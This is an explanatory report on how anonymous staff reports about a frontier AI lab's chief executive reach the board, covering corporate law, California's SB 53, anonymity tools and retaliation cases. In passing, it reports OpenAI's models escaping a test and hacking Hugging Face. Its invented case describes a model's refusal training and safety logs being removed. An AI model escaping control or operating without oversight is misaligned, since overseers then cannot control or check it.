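# Anonymous staff reports to AI company boards when the chief executive is accused

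## The chief executive, the board and staff reports

An anonymous staff report about a chief executive is an accusation or warning, intended for the board of directors, that an employee files inside the company without giving a name. At a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the report might concern fraud or harassment, as at any company. It might also allege, for example, that the chief executive approved a model's release before the safety tests had finished, or hid a bad result from the directors. Outsiders have little chance of discovering such things. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account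 while governments do not effectively oversee them. They asked the labs for, among other things, a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board. Such a channel is only useful if the directors can act on the reports they receive, which is in doubt when the accused is the person who normally keeps them informed.

### Who does what in a company

Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, a company's board manages its business and affairs or directs their management, unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. The section applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both Delaware corporations. But few boards run a large company day to day. Directors usually meet a few times a year, many have other jobs, and they appoint a chief executive to run the company between meetings. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language account of its company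 law, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. OpenAI's directors used that power in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days.

The chief executive often sits on the board too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair of the board. So "the board" is a slightly misleading address for a complaint about the chief executive. The employee wants to reach the independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company or its management.

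Several people and offices stand between the employee and those directors. The general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, represents the company and not any executive personally. But in most companies the general counsel works for the chief executive, who has a large say over the lawyer's pay and prospects. The compliance team, which often answers to the general counsel, receives, sorts and investigates reports that somebody has broken a law or a company policy. It exists partly because of the directors' own legal duties. According to the State of Delaware, directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the law, and must monitor whether senior management follows them. In practice, directors do much of that monitoring through staff whom senior management employs.

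A hotline is a telephone line or web form, often run by an outside vendor, through which employees can send reports anonymously. The vendor forwards each report, without judging it, to whomever the company has chosen, typically the compliance team. The audit committee is a small group of independent directors who oversee the company's accounts and, in many companies, its handling of complaints. It is the most obvious place inside the company to report the chief executive, because its members don't work for the chief executive and, if the committee is properly independent, don't depend on that person for money.

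### Listed and private labs

A lab's obligation to have these arrangements depends on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing standards relating to audit committees* requires American exchanges to bar any company without a qualifying audit committee. Every member must be a director. None may accept consulting or advisory fees from the company beyond their board pay, and none may be an "affiliated person", a category that depends mainly on who controls whom. The committee must set up a procedure for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee thinks appropriate.

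These powers are fairly strong, but the anonymous procedure is only required to cover "questionable accounting or auditing matters." An employee of a listed lab who suspects the chief executive of inflating revenue has a federally mandated path to independent directors, but one who suspects the chief executive of overriding a model's safety limit has no such path under this rule. Companies can widen the procedure voluntarily, and many do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for certain safety concerns.

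The Code of Federal Regulations gives newly listed companies time to meet the independence standard for audit committees. All but one of the committee's members may fall short of it for the first 90 days after the company's share registration takes effect, and a minority may do so for a year. Two of the labs are new to the stock market. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, after raising $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its 90-day allowance, if used, would run into February 2027. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX shortly before SpaceX's listing in June, which Ruwitch (2026) described in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta runs its AI lab in-house; both parent companies have been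 public for years. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the audit committee that might receive a report about AI also oversees an advertising or rocket business.

OpenAI is the large exception. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a possible listing, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quoted Altman as ruling out a listing that year. Until it lists, the federal audit-committee rule does not bind it, and how staff reports reach its directors depends on state law and its own policies.

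Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some of Nasdaq's requirements about independent directors, but the federal rule on audit committees has no such exemption.

### Why the normal route fails

Staff see the chief executive's conduct, but directors get nearly all their information from executives. A staff report about the chief executive therefore has to reach the board by another route.

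Ordinarily, bad news passes from an engineer to a manager, then to a vice-president, then to the chief executive, who tells the board if the matter is serious. Detail is lost along the way, but the chief executive has a decent reason to pass the news on, since directors who find out later will want to know why they weren't told. When the news is about the chief executive, that reason disappears, and everyone else in the chain has a career that the accused can advance or end. At a small company, an engineer might know a director well enough to phone. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and most of them have presumably never spoken to a director.

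Company law assumes that directors will get their information from management. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, since no part-time director can check everything. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read what management gives them critically and not "accept it blindly", but those who are too trusting face little penalty. Courts step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's founding document may also exempt directors from personally paying damages for lapses of care.

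A director who has read an accusation against the chief executive is more legally exposed than one who has not. Delaware law treats monitoring senior management as part of a director's duty of loyalty, and a company cannot excuse its directors from personal liability for breaching that duty. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a board that receives reports about its chief executive has to respond to them, while a board that receives none can rely on its briefings and stay well within the law. Directors do not necessarily prefer ignorance, and many would be appalled to learn what had failed to reach them. But the law gives them only a weak incentive to set up a channel that bypasses the chief executive before any report arrives.

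### An invented example

In this invented case, an engineer at a frontier lab looks after the servers that hold the company's unreleased models. She finds a copy of the newest model on a machine that belongs to no team. According to the record of the request, the chief executive ordered the copy for personal use and had two colleagues remove its safeguards: they undid the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and they switched off the filters and logs that would let safety staff see what anyone asked it to do.

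She has seen a record of an order, but she has not seen anyone use the model and does not know what it is for. There could be an innocent explanation. Labs do keep versions of their models without safeguards to test what the models can do without them, and "personal use" might be a careless phrase on a form. The directors might even know about it. She cannot easily ask, because only half a dozen people can open that record and a question would identify her.

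It is also unclear which rule, if any, the chief executive has broken. The order may not be illegal. It does not look like an accounting matter, although a determined lawyer could argue that an executive who takes expensive computing power for private purposes is taking company property. The order is serious because one person would have sole use of a system more capable than anything the public has, and no one could check what that person did with it. A board would surely want to know that, but board papers do not include this kind of fact. Later sections examine the case in light of the law, the limits of anonymity and the evidence that directors would need.

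### Hear, credit, act

Three tests order what follows: whether directors hear such a report, whether they can credit it, and whether they can act on it.

A board has heard a report only if at least one director other than the accused has received its substance, without the accused controlling its timing or wording. Suppose the engineer uses the hotline, the compliance team passes her message to the general counsel, and the general counsel asks the chief executive about it. Three months later the directors see a line in a table showing one report about model access, now closed. The company's records would show that the board had received information about the report, but no director would have received its substance.

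Directors credit an accusation when they take it seriously enough to investigate and have the means to reach their own view. An anonymous message might come from someone who misread a log or has a grudge, so scepticism is reasonable. But the obvious people to ask are the accused and those who work for the accused. According to the State of Delaware, courts judging whether directors took enough care over a decision look at how much time they had, what information they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it, and whether they took expert advice. Those questions suit an accusation quite well. In the engineer's case, the answers would depend on whether the directors could get the server records, and an expert able to read them, before anyone could alter or delete them.

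Under the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the minimum number for a valid meeting), and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's own rules require more. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore meet and three of them can carry a motion. They may meet by telephone, but a decision without a meeting needs the written consent of every director, and the chief executive may be one of them. A board can avoid needing the chief executive's consent by giving the matter to a committee on which the chief executive does not sit. Such a committee can hold almost all of the board's powers, at both private and listed companies.

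However, the holders of a majority of the shares in an ordinary Delaware company can remove any director, with or without cause. If the accused chief executive or loyal shareholders hold those votes, directors who dismiss the chief executive can lose their seats within days. A company's charter can change this by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, since only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's charter does this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. An entity that belongs to the seven founders, including the chief executive, has 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining seats.

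## The 2024 letter and California's law on anonymous reporting

Thirteen employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. The letter said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Whistleblower law offered little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them broke no law. They also doubted that the labs' unusual governance structures would make up for these gaps.

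Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign openly. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories asked every lab to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned.
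2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

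In the last principle, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public. A lab that built a good channel could therefore expect fewer leaks.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained the reasoning behind each principle in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. An employee who needs an anonymous channel may already distrust the people who govern the company, who have an incentive to play down anything embarrassing. So he wanted each report to reach somebody outside the company at the same time as the board. In his example of a good channel, a report goes simultaneously to every director, an employee at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single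 director who can tell who is calling and can keep the matter quiet. He also hoped the independent organisation would have enough standing to say publicly, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

Saunders's good example fits reports about a chief executive imperfectly, though he was not writing about chief executives in particular. "Every director" includes a chief executive who sits on the board, so the chief executive would get the report on the first day. Outsiders would have it too, so the chief executive could not suppress it, but could start preparing a defence or deleting records.

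Replying to the letter, an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the company's anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. In the statement as Axios quoted it, OpenAI did not specify who reads the hotline's reports, and a committee that includes company staff is not fully independent of management. Still, internal channels were becoming normal by April 2025, when the groups sponsoring SB 53 told legislators that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

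### What the California clause requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Subdivision (e) of Labor Code section 1107.1 covers the internal reporting channel (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). It applies only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

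Such a company must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, but the statute does not define "reasonable". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive whom a report might accuse. The clause does not rule out either arrangement.

The process is for covered employees, whose jobs make them responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds this phrase ambiguous because it could cover anyone with a part in information security or only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. Contractors are not covered, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Luskin objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the definition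 also excludes consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern such incidents. This matters a good deal when the chief executive is accused, because an assistant, a finance manager or a lawyer will often see more of a chief executive's conduct than a safety researcher does, and none of them has an obvious claim to be covered.

To use the channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information shows either that a catastrophic risk puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency chapter, which governs what labs must publish and report about safety. The law's protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Luskin's complaint that the law demands more than good faith is therefore correct about this protection, but not about access to the channel. An employee with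 an honest but poorly founded suspicion may use the channel and then find that this protection does not apply.

Each month the company must update the reporter on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since the reporter is anonymous, the company needs a way to write to them without knowing who they are, such as a numbered case on a vendor's website. The clause implies that the company will investigate but doesn't expressly require it to, and it sets no deadline. A company could probably reply "still under review" for a long time without violating the clause.

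At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature because it gives the board an overview of staff concerns and how the company handles them. The duty covers the "disclosures and responses", so a table that only counted the quarter's reports would probably not comply. But a report filed just after a quarterly update could wait three months for the next one, and the statute does not specify who prepares the material that directors see.

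The differences from the letter's proposal are considerable:

| | Anonymous process in the letter | Labor Code 1107.1(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Current and former employees | Covered employees; no provision for former ones |
| Who receives the report | The board, regulators and an independent organisation | The company, which shares reports with officers and directors each quarter |
| Subject | Any risk-related concern | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency chapter |
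| Anonymity | "Verifiably" anonymous | Anonymous, with no requirement that the reporter can verify it |

Other parts of section 1107.1 protect covered employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and let them use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. But employees have to make that report separately, so a report under SB 53 can stay inside the company. Saunders's scheme would automatically send every report to an outsider.

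### Would the engineer's report qualify?

The engineer who found the chief executive's private, unguarded copy of a model looks after servers that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Labor Code counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death, injury or loss of property. Preventing such access is arguably part of her job, so on a broad reading she is a covered employee. A narrow reading would exclude her, and the company would not have to let her use the channel.

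The danger she fears fits the law badly. Under the full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's handling of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
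- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft, however large, that a human directs a model to commit. A chief executive who told the company's model to break into a rival's network would therefore fall outside the law, because the executive would be supervising the model and the model would be following instructions. If that reading is right, SB 53 largely misses the abuse most specific to chief executives, which is using the company's own models for private ends.

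She has a few arguments left. Help with weapons counts even when a human asks for it, so she could claim that an unguarded copy might help somebody make a pathogen. But she has no evidence that anybody wants to, so the danger is hard to call specific. She could also argue that a model left to work alone for days on a vague instruction has no "meaningful" oversight even though a person started it, and the text is unclear on this. The company might answer that one executive's private use is not the developer's activity, although two employees carried out the order on a company machine.

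A breach of the company's published safety framework is a much better ground for a report. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with such a framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. Breaking the framework violates the transparency chapter, and an employee can report that without showing that anyone might die. A working group convened by Newsom had pointed out that a risky act might violate a company's safety policy without breaking any law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 partly closes that gap by giving the published framework legal force.

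How much this helps the engineer depends on what her employer wrote in its framework. If the company promised that two people outside the chief executive's control must approve every copy of unreleased weights, and that it would log all use, the order breaks that promise. If it promised only "appropriate controls", she will struggle to name the breach. The company might also argue that the chief executive's approval was enough to authorise the transfer. That is a fairly good argument unless the framework limits what the chief executive may approve alone.

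Another ground is that a large frontier developer may not make materially misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. Suppose the company has publicly claimed that safety staff monitor all internal use of its models. The unlogged copy makes that claim false. The statute exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might excuse staff who drafted the claim without knowing about the copy, but a chief executive who approved the text would be harder to excuse.

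Finally, she might report a violation of some other law, such as theft of the company's computing power. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking a state or federal law and reports it to a suitable recipient. But it does not require companies to provide an anonymous channel or share reports with directors every quarter. LawAI thinks that all employees can most likely use the SB 53 channel to report violations of law, but concedes that companies may not give everyone access.

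So the engineer would do best to present her report as one about the safety framework and to name the provision she thinks the order broke. This may get the report into the quarterly material, but directors could read it as a complaint about access procedures and miss that one person has private control of a powerful model. She should state that too, even though it may have no legal weight.

### How the clause narrowed

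Earlier versions of the bill would have covered the danger in her case more readily. In the March 2025 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, any employee could use the channel, but only to report a "critical risk", which then meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The listed risks included a cyberattack, with no condition about human involvement. That version already included quarterly sharing with directors, but not the framework. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, turned it into a broader transparency bill in July, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

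The July version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among a model's dangerous capabilities. The word "assist" would have covered a model helping a chief executive to hack a competitor. That version also counted unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed, and it protected contractors as well as employees.

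Amendments in early September removed much of this. According to the September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments dropped contractors, limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" with a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. They lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 people to 50, which widened the law slightly.

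It is only partly known who asked for these changes. San Francisco Public Press traced the whistleblower amendments to September 2–5. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the outlet that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. A covered employee can report a company's violation of its framework before anyone is hurt, so the same investigation went too far in concluding that the law generally protects employees only once harm has occurred or if they can predict a catastrophe. The harm requirements are in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps decide who counts as a covered employee.

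The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought that even the narrowed clause went too far. They argued that "specific and substantial danger" is subjective, that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that existing law draws a clearer line by protecting reports of illegal acts. The engineer's case gives them some support, since her claim about danger is less clear than her claim about the framework, if the framework is precise. But a lab writes its own framework, and an employee can't report a breach of commitments that the lab left out.

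### Coverage and enforcement in late 2026

SB 53 creates no public register of covered companies, and each company has to work out for itself whether the law applies. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is almost certainly out of date. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so xAI should be well over it since merging with SpaceX, and Google and Meta are far above it. Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that the bill would govern developers "like Anthropic". The main remaining uncertainty is computing power, which labs rarely disclose in full. All five companies probably qualify by now, though *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

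No enforcement action under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties of up to $1 million, which are for breaches of the transparency chapter. The duty to run an anonymous channel is instead in the Labor Code, where LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation. A fine that size gives a company with more than $500 million in revenue little reason to build a good channel. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state therefore relies on staff to reveal breaches, including any failure to provide the anonymous channel.

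From January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It may leave out reports that employees filed only inside their companies, so it may not show how many reports reached directors.

Lawmakers may revise SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The law had not covered that hack, an omission Wiener called a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen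 AI guardrails*, 2026).

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's frontier AI law with those that New York and Illinois now have. According to San Francisco Public Press, New York protects AI whistleblowers only through its general whistleblower law. That law covers employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York would not have to match her concern to a list of things a model might do, or predict more than 50 casualties.

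Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with five colleagues from both parties on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee (U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). Luskin prefers it to SB 53 because it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report in good faith, and would set no minimum for deaths or financial damage. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By June 2026 the bill had not advanced since its referral, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Legisletter's summary lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss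 as those a worker could safely warn, but does not list directors.

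## Anonymity and the fear of retaliation

An employee who can use an anonymous channel still has to decide whether to trust it. On a typical web hotline, she fills in a form on an outside vendor's site and chooses a password, and the site gives her a case number. The vendor forwards her report to the company under that number. If the investigators have a question, they post it to the case, and she reads it the next time she logs in. They can exchange messages for months without her giving a name or an email address. But if she loses the case number or becomes too afraid to log in, the investigators have no other way to reach her.

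An ordinary web server receives each visitor's internet address, so an employee who reports through a hotline website must trust the vendor that runs it to delete hers, even though the vendor works for her employer. The computer she uses may be a bigger risk. Many companies log the sites that work laptops visit, and a security team could search those logs for anyone who opened the hotline page on the day of the report. A document she attaches may also carry her name in its hidden data.

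The 2024 letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, which would let an employee check for herself that her identity is protected. It did not specify a method, but existing tools could provide much of that protection. The Tor network passes a connection through several volunteers' computers, which hides its origin from the receiving site. If the reporting system's vendor publishes the code that runs on the employee's device, an outside expert can check what it sends.

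Proving to the directors that an anonymous message came from an employee is difficult, because an ordinary staff login would identify the sender. One solution is a ring signature. Every employee holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The reporter signs her message using her own secret key and the list of everyone's public keys. Anyone can then confirm that someone on the list signed it, but not which person. If the company gave her a list on which all the other keys were fake, it would know that she had signed, so staff need a way to confirm that they all see the same list.

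### What the report gives away

Even if a hotline's software works perfectly, the details in a report can identify who wrote it. Take the engineer who found the chief executive's private copy of an unreleased model, and suppose 40 people know about the project that produced the model. In her report, she mentions a remark from a meeting that 12 of them attended and quotes the record of the chief executive's order, which six people can open. Only three of those six were at the meeting, so the report has three possible authors. If the company logs each viewing of the record, and two of the three haven't opened it since the spring, she is the only possible author left.

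She could leave out the meeting, which would double the number of suspects to six. If she also left out the record, she could be any of the 40, but the directors would have only a rumour. The details that would make directors believe her are mostly the ones that identify her, so she might do better to tell them where to look than to explain how she knows. If she asked them to order a full inventory of copies of the newest model, they could find the copy without her account of the record.

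Wrongly guessing who made a report can also harm staff who didn't make it. A chief executive who suspects three people might move all three off the servers, including two who reported nothing.

Her writing style is another clue. A lab has strong language models and, usually, years of its employees' internal messages. Somebody could give a model the report and a sample of each suspect's writing, and ask which suspect most likely wrote it. This is much easier than searching a company of thousands, because the facts in the report have already narrowed the suspects to three. The answer could still be wrong, particularly if the three work on one team and have picked up each other's habits, but a chief executive who wants a culprit may not demand much certainty. The engineer can have a model rewrite her report in a neutral style, though the new version would still contain the same facts. She shouldn't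 use a company account for this, because her draft would stay in the logs.

### The chief executive who looked for the author

Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, ordered a search of this kind in 2016. On June 21 a member of the bank's board received an anonymous letter from someone claiming to be a shareholder. It raised concerns about a new employee and how the bank had hired him, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the FCA (2018). The employee was Tim Main, a friend and former colleague of Staley's from JPMorgan, Personnel Today reported. Three days later a senior manager in the United States received a second letter with very similar concerns. The writers said they worked in Main's new division, the Financial Institutions Group, and signed the letter "Concerned FIGers", according to WealthBriefing.

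Staley thought the first letter was an unfair and malicious attack on Main. He told the bank's security department to find its author, and the bank's chief information security officer brought in an American cybersecurity analyst to help. Britain's other banking regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), found that Staley saw a real possibility that the same people had sent both letters. Yet he believed they were outsiders, even though one letter was signed by "FIGers", and he failed to appreciate the real risk that they worked for Barclays.

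On June 29 Staley learned that the compliance team might be treating the first letter as a whistleblower's report. Senior colleagues, including some from compliance, advised him not to look for the author, and he agreed. In July, however, he wrongly came to believe that he had clearance, and the search resumed. Barclays asked the US Postal Service for help at some point but never identified the author.

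In May 2018 the two British regulators publicly censured Staley for breaking a rule that required him to act with "due skill, care and diligence". They fined him a combined £642,430, a sum that took account of his early settlement. The FCA announced that the regulators had also ordered Barclays to report to them every year on whistleblowing cases that involved its senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

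In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays itself $15 million for failing to put effective governance and controls around its whistleblowing programme, according to slides on the case by the law firm Mayer Brown (*Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing*, 2019). Barclays told its investors that it had also agreed to further reporting and remedial work. Maria Vullo, who led the department, said that conduct at the top had created an atmosphere in which employees "might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns (Retail Banker International, *Barclays fined $15m in US for trying to identify whistleblower*).

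The board's response was mixed. In its slides, Mayer Brown credits the bank with commissioning a broad, independent review. The bank also cut Staley's bonus by £500,000, bringing the total cost to him to about £1.14 million, but he kept his job. Staff could reasonably have concluded that a chief executive who tries to identify an anonymous critic will lose money but still be their boss.

The PRA declined to comment on whether the allegations about Main were accurate. Staley was penalized for trying to identify the letters' author, so the penalty did not depend on whether the letters were accurate. Anonymous reporters need that kind of rule because they often cannot know at the start whether an investigation will confirm their allegations.

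The case also depended on powers that no regulator has over an AI lab. British regulators approve the individuals who may run a bank and can punish them personally. In California, no regulator approves the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic, and no lab has to tell the state when it tries to identify an anonymous employee.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules do not expressly ban a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously. They mostly address what the company does to her after it has identified her. The engineer's lawyer could make a decent but untested argument that a process is neither "anonymous" nor "reasonable" if the company tries to identify the people who use it.

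Suppose the lab dismisses the engineer a month after her report, and she counts as a covered employee. If she sues, she must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not be the main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This standard is stricter than hers and should make a vague complaint about her performance hard to sustain. If she wins, the court may also award reasonable attorney's fees.

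Anonymity makes the first step of a retaliation claim harder for an employee. A company can hardly retaliate for a report if nobody there knew who wrote it, so its natural defence is that nobody knew. To win, she would have to reveal that she was the author and then show that the chief executive had guessed. If only three people could have written the report, a court might well believe her. Evidence of a search for the author would help her case considerably, though a careful chief executive would leave none.

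A covered employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order before the trial, for instance one that keeps her in her job. The judge can issue it if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must weigh the "chilling effect" on other covered employees as well as the harm to her. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it cannot stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

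It is less clear that the law protects her for using the hotline at all. The retaliation clause covers reports to federal authorities, the state's attorney general, anyone who has authority over the reporter, and any fellow covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A hotline vendor is none of these, and a compliance officer may not be a covered employee. LawAI nonetheless reads SB 53 as clearly prohibiting retaliation against those who qualify to use the internal channel. A court would probably agree, since it would be odd for legislators to require a channel and leave its users unprotected, but a company's lawyers could use the clause's wording to argue otherwise.

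An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to be protected. This difference matters most when anonymity fails. LawAI points out that if someone identifies an employee who filed an honest report on weak evidence, the company can punish her and she has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation. The engineer is in a better position, at least for her claim about the safety framework, because she has seen a record of the order.

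The $10,000 maximum fine applies to retaliation too, but LawAI thinks a lawsuit for damages could deter it more. It also notes that SB 53, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, does not protect relatives. This gap matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. If the engineer's husband worked at the same lab, the lab could punish her through his job.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

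OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers who had dealt with its board, both times citing their handling of information. None of them had anonymously accused the chief executive, but their former colleagues have to judge from cases like these what might happen to someone who did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. By his own account, he wrote a memo in 2023 that called the company's security far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and he sent it to some directors after a security incident. He has said that OpenAI formally warned him for sending it and told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal in the spring of 2024. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

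OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on reporting by The Information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers*. The Decoder also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier. Aschenbrenner has said that some of the questions he faced at his dismissal were about his loyalty to the company, according to HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site. The company might have dismissed him for a leak, for going to the directors, for being on the losing side of a power struggle, or for more than one of these reasons.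 The public evidence doesn't settle how much each of them counted.

The second case is from autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. When the news broke on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

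A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter says he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives). He also kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The letter mentions a rumour that one of the reasons was a shared "board-level memo", and they say nobody had raised this with them.

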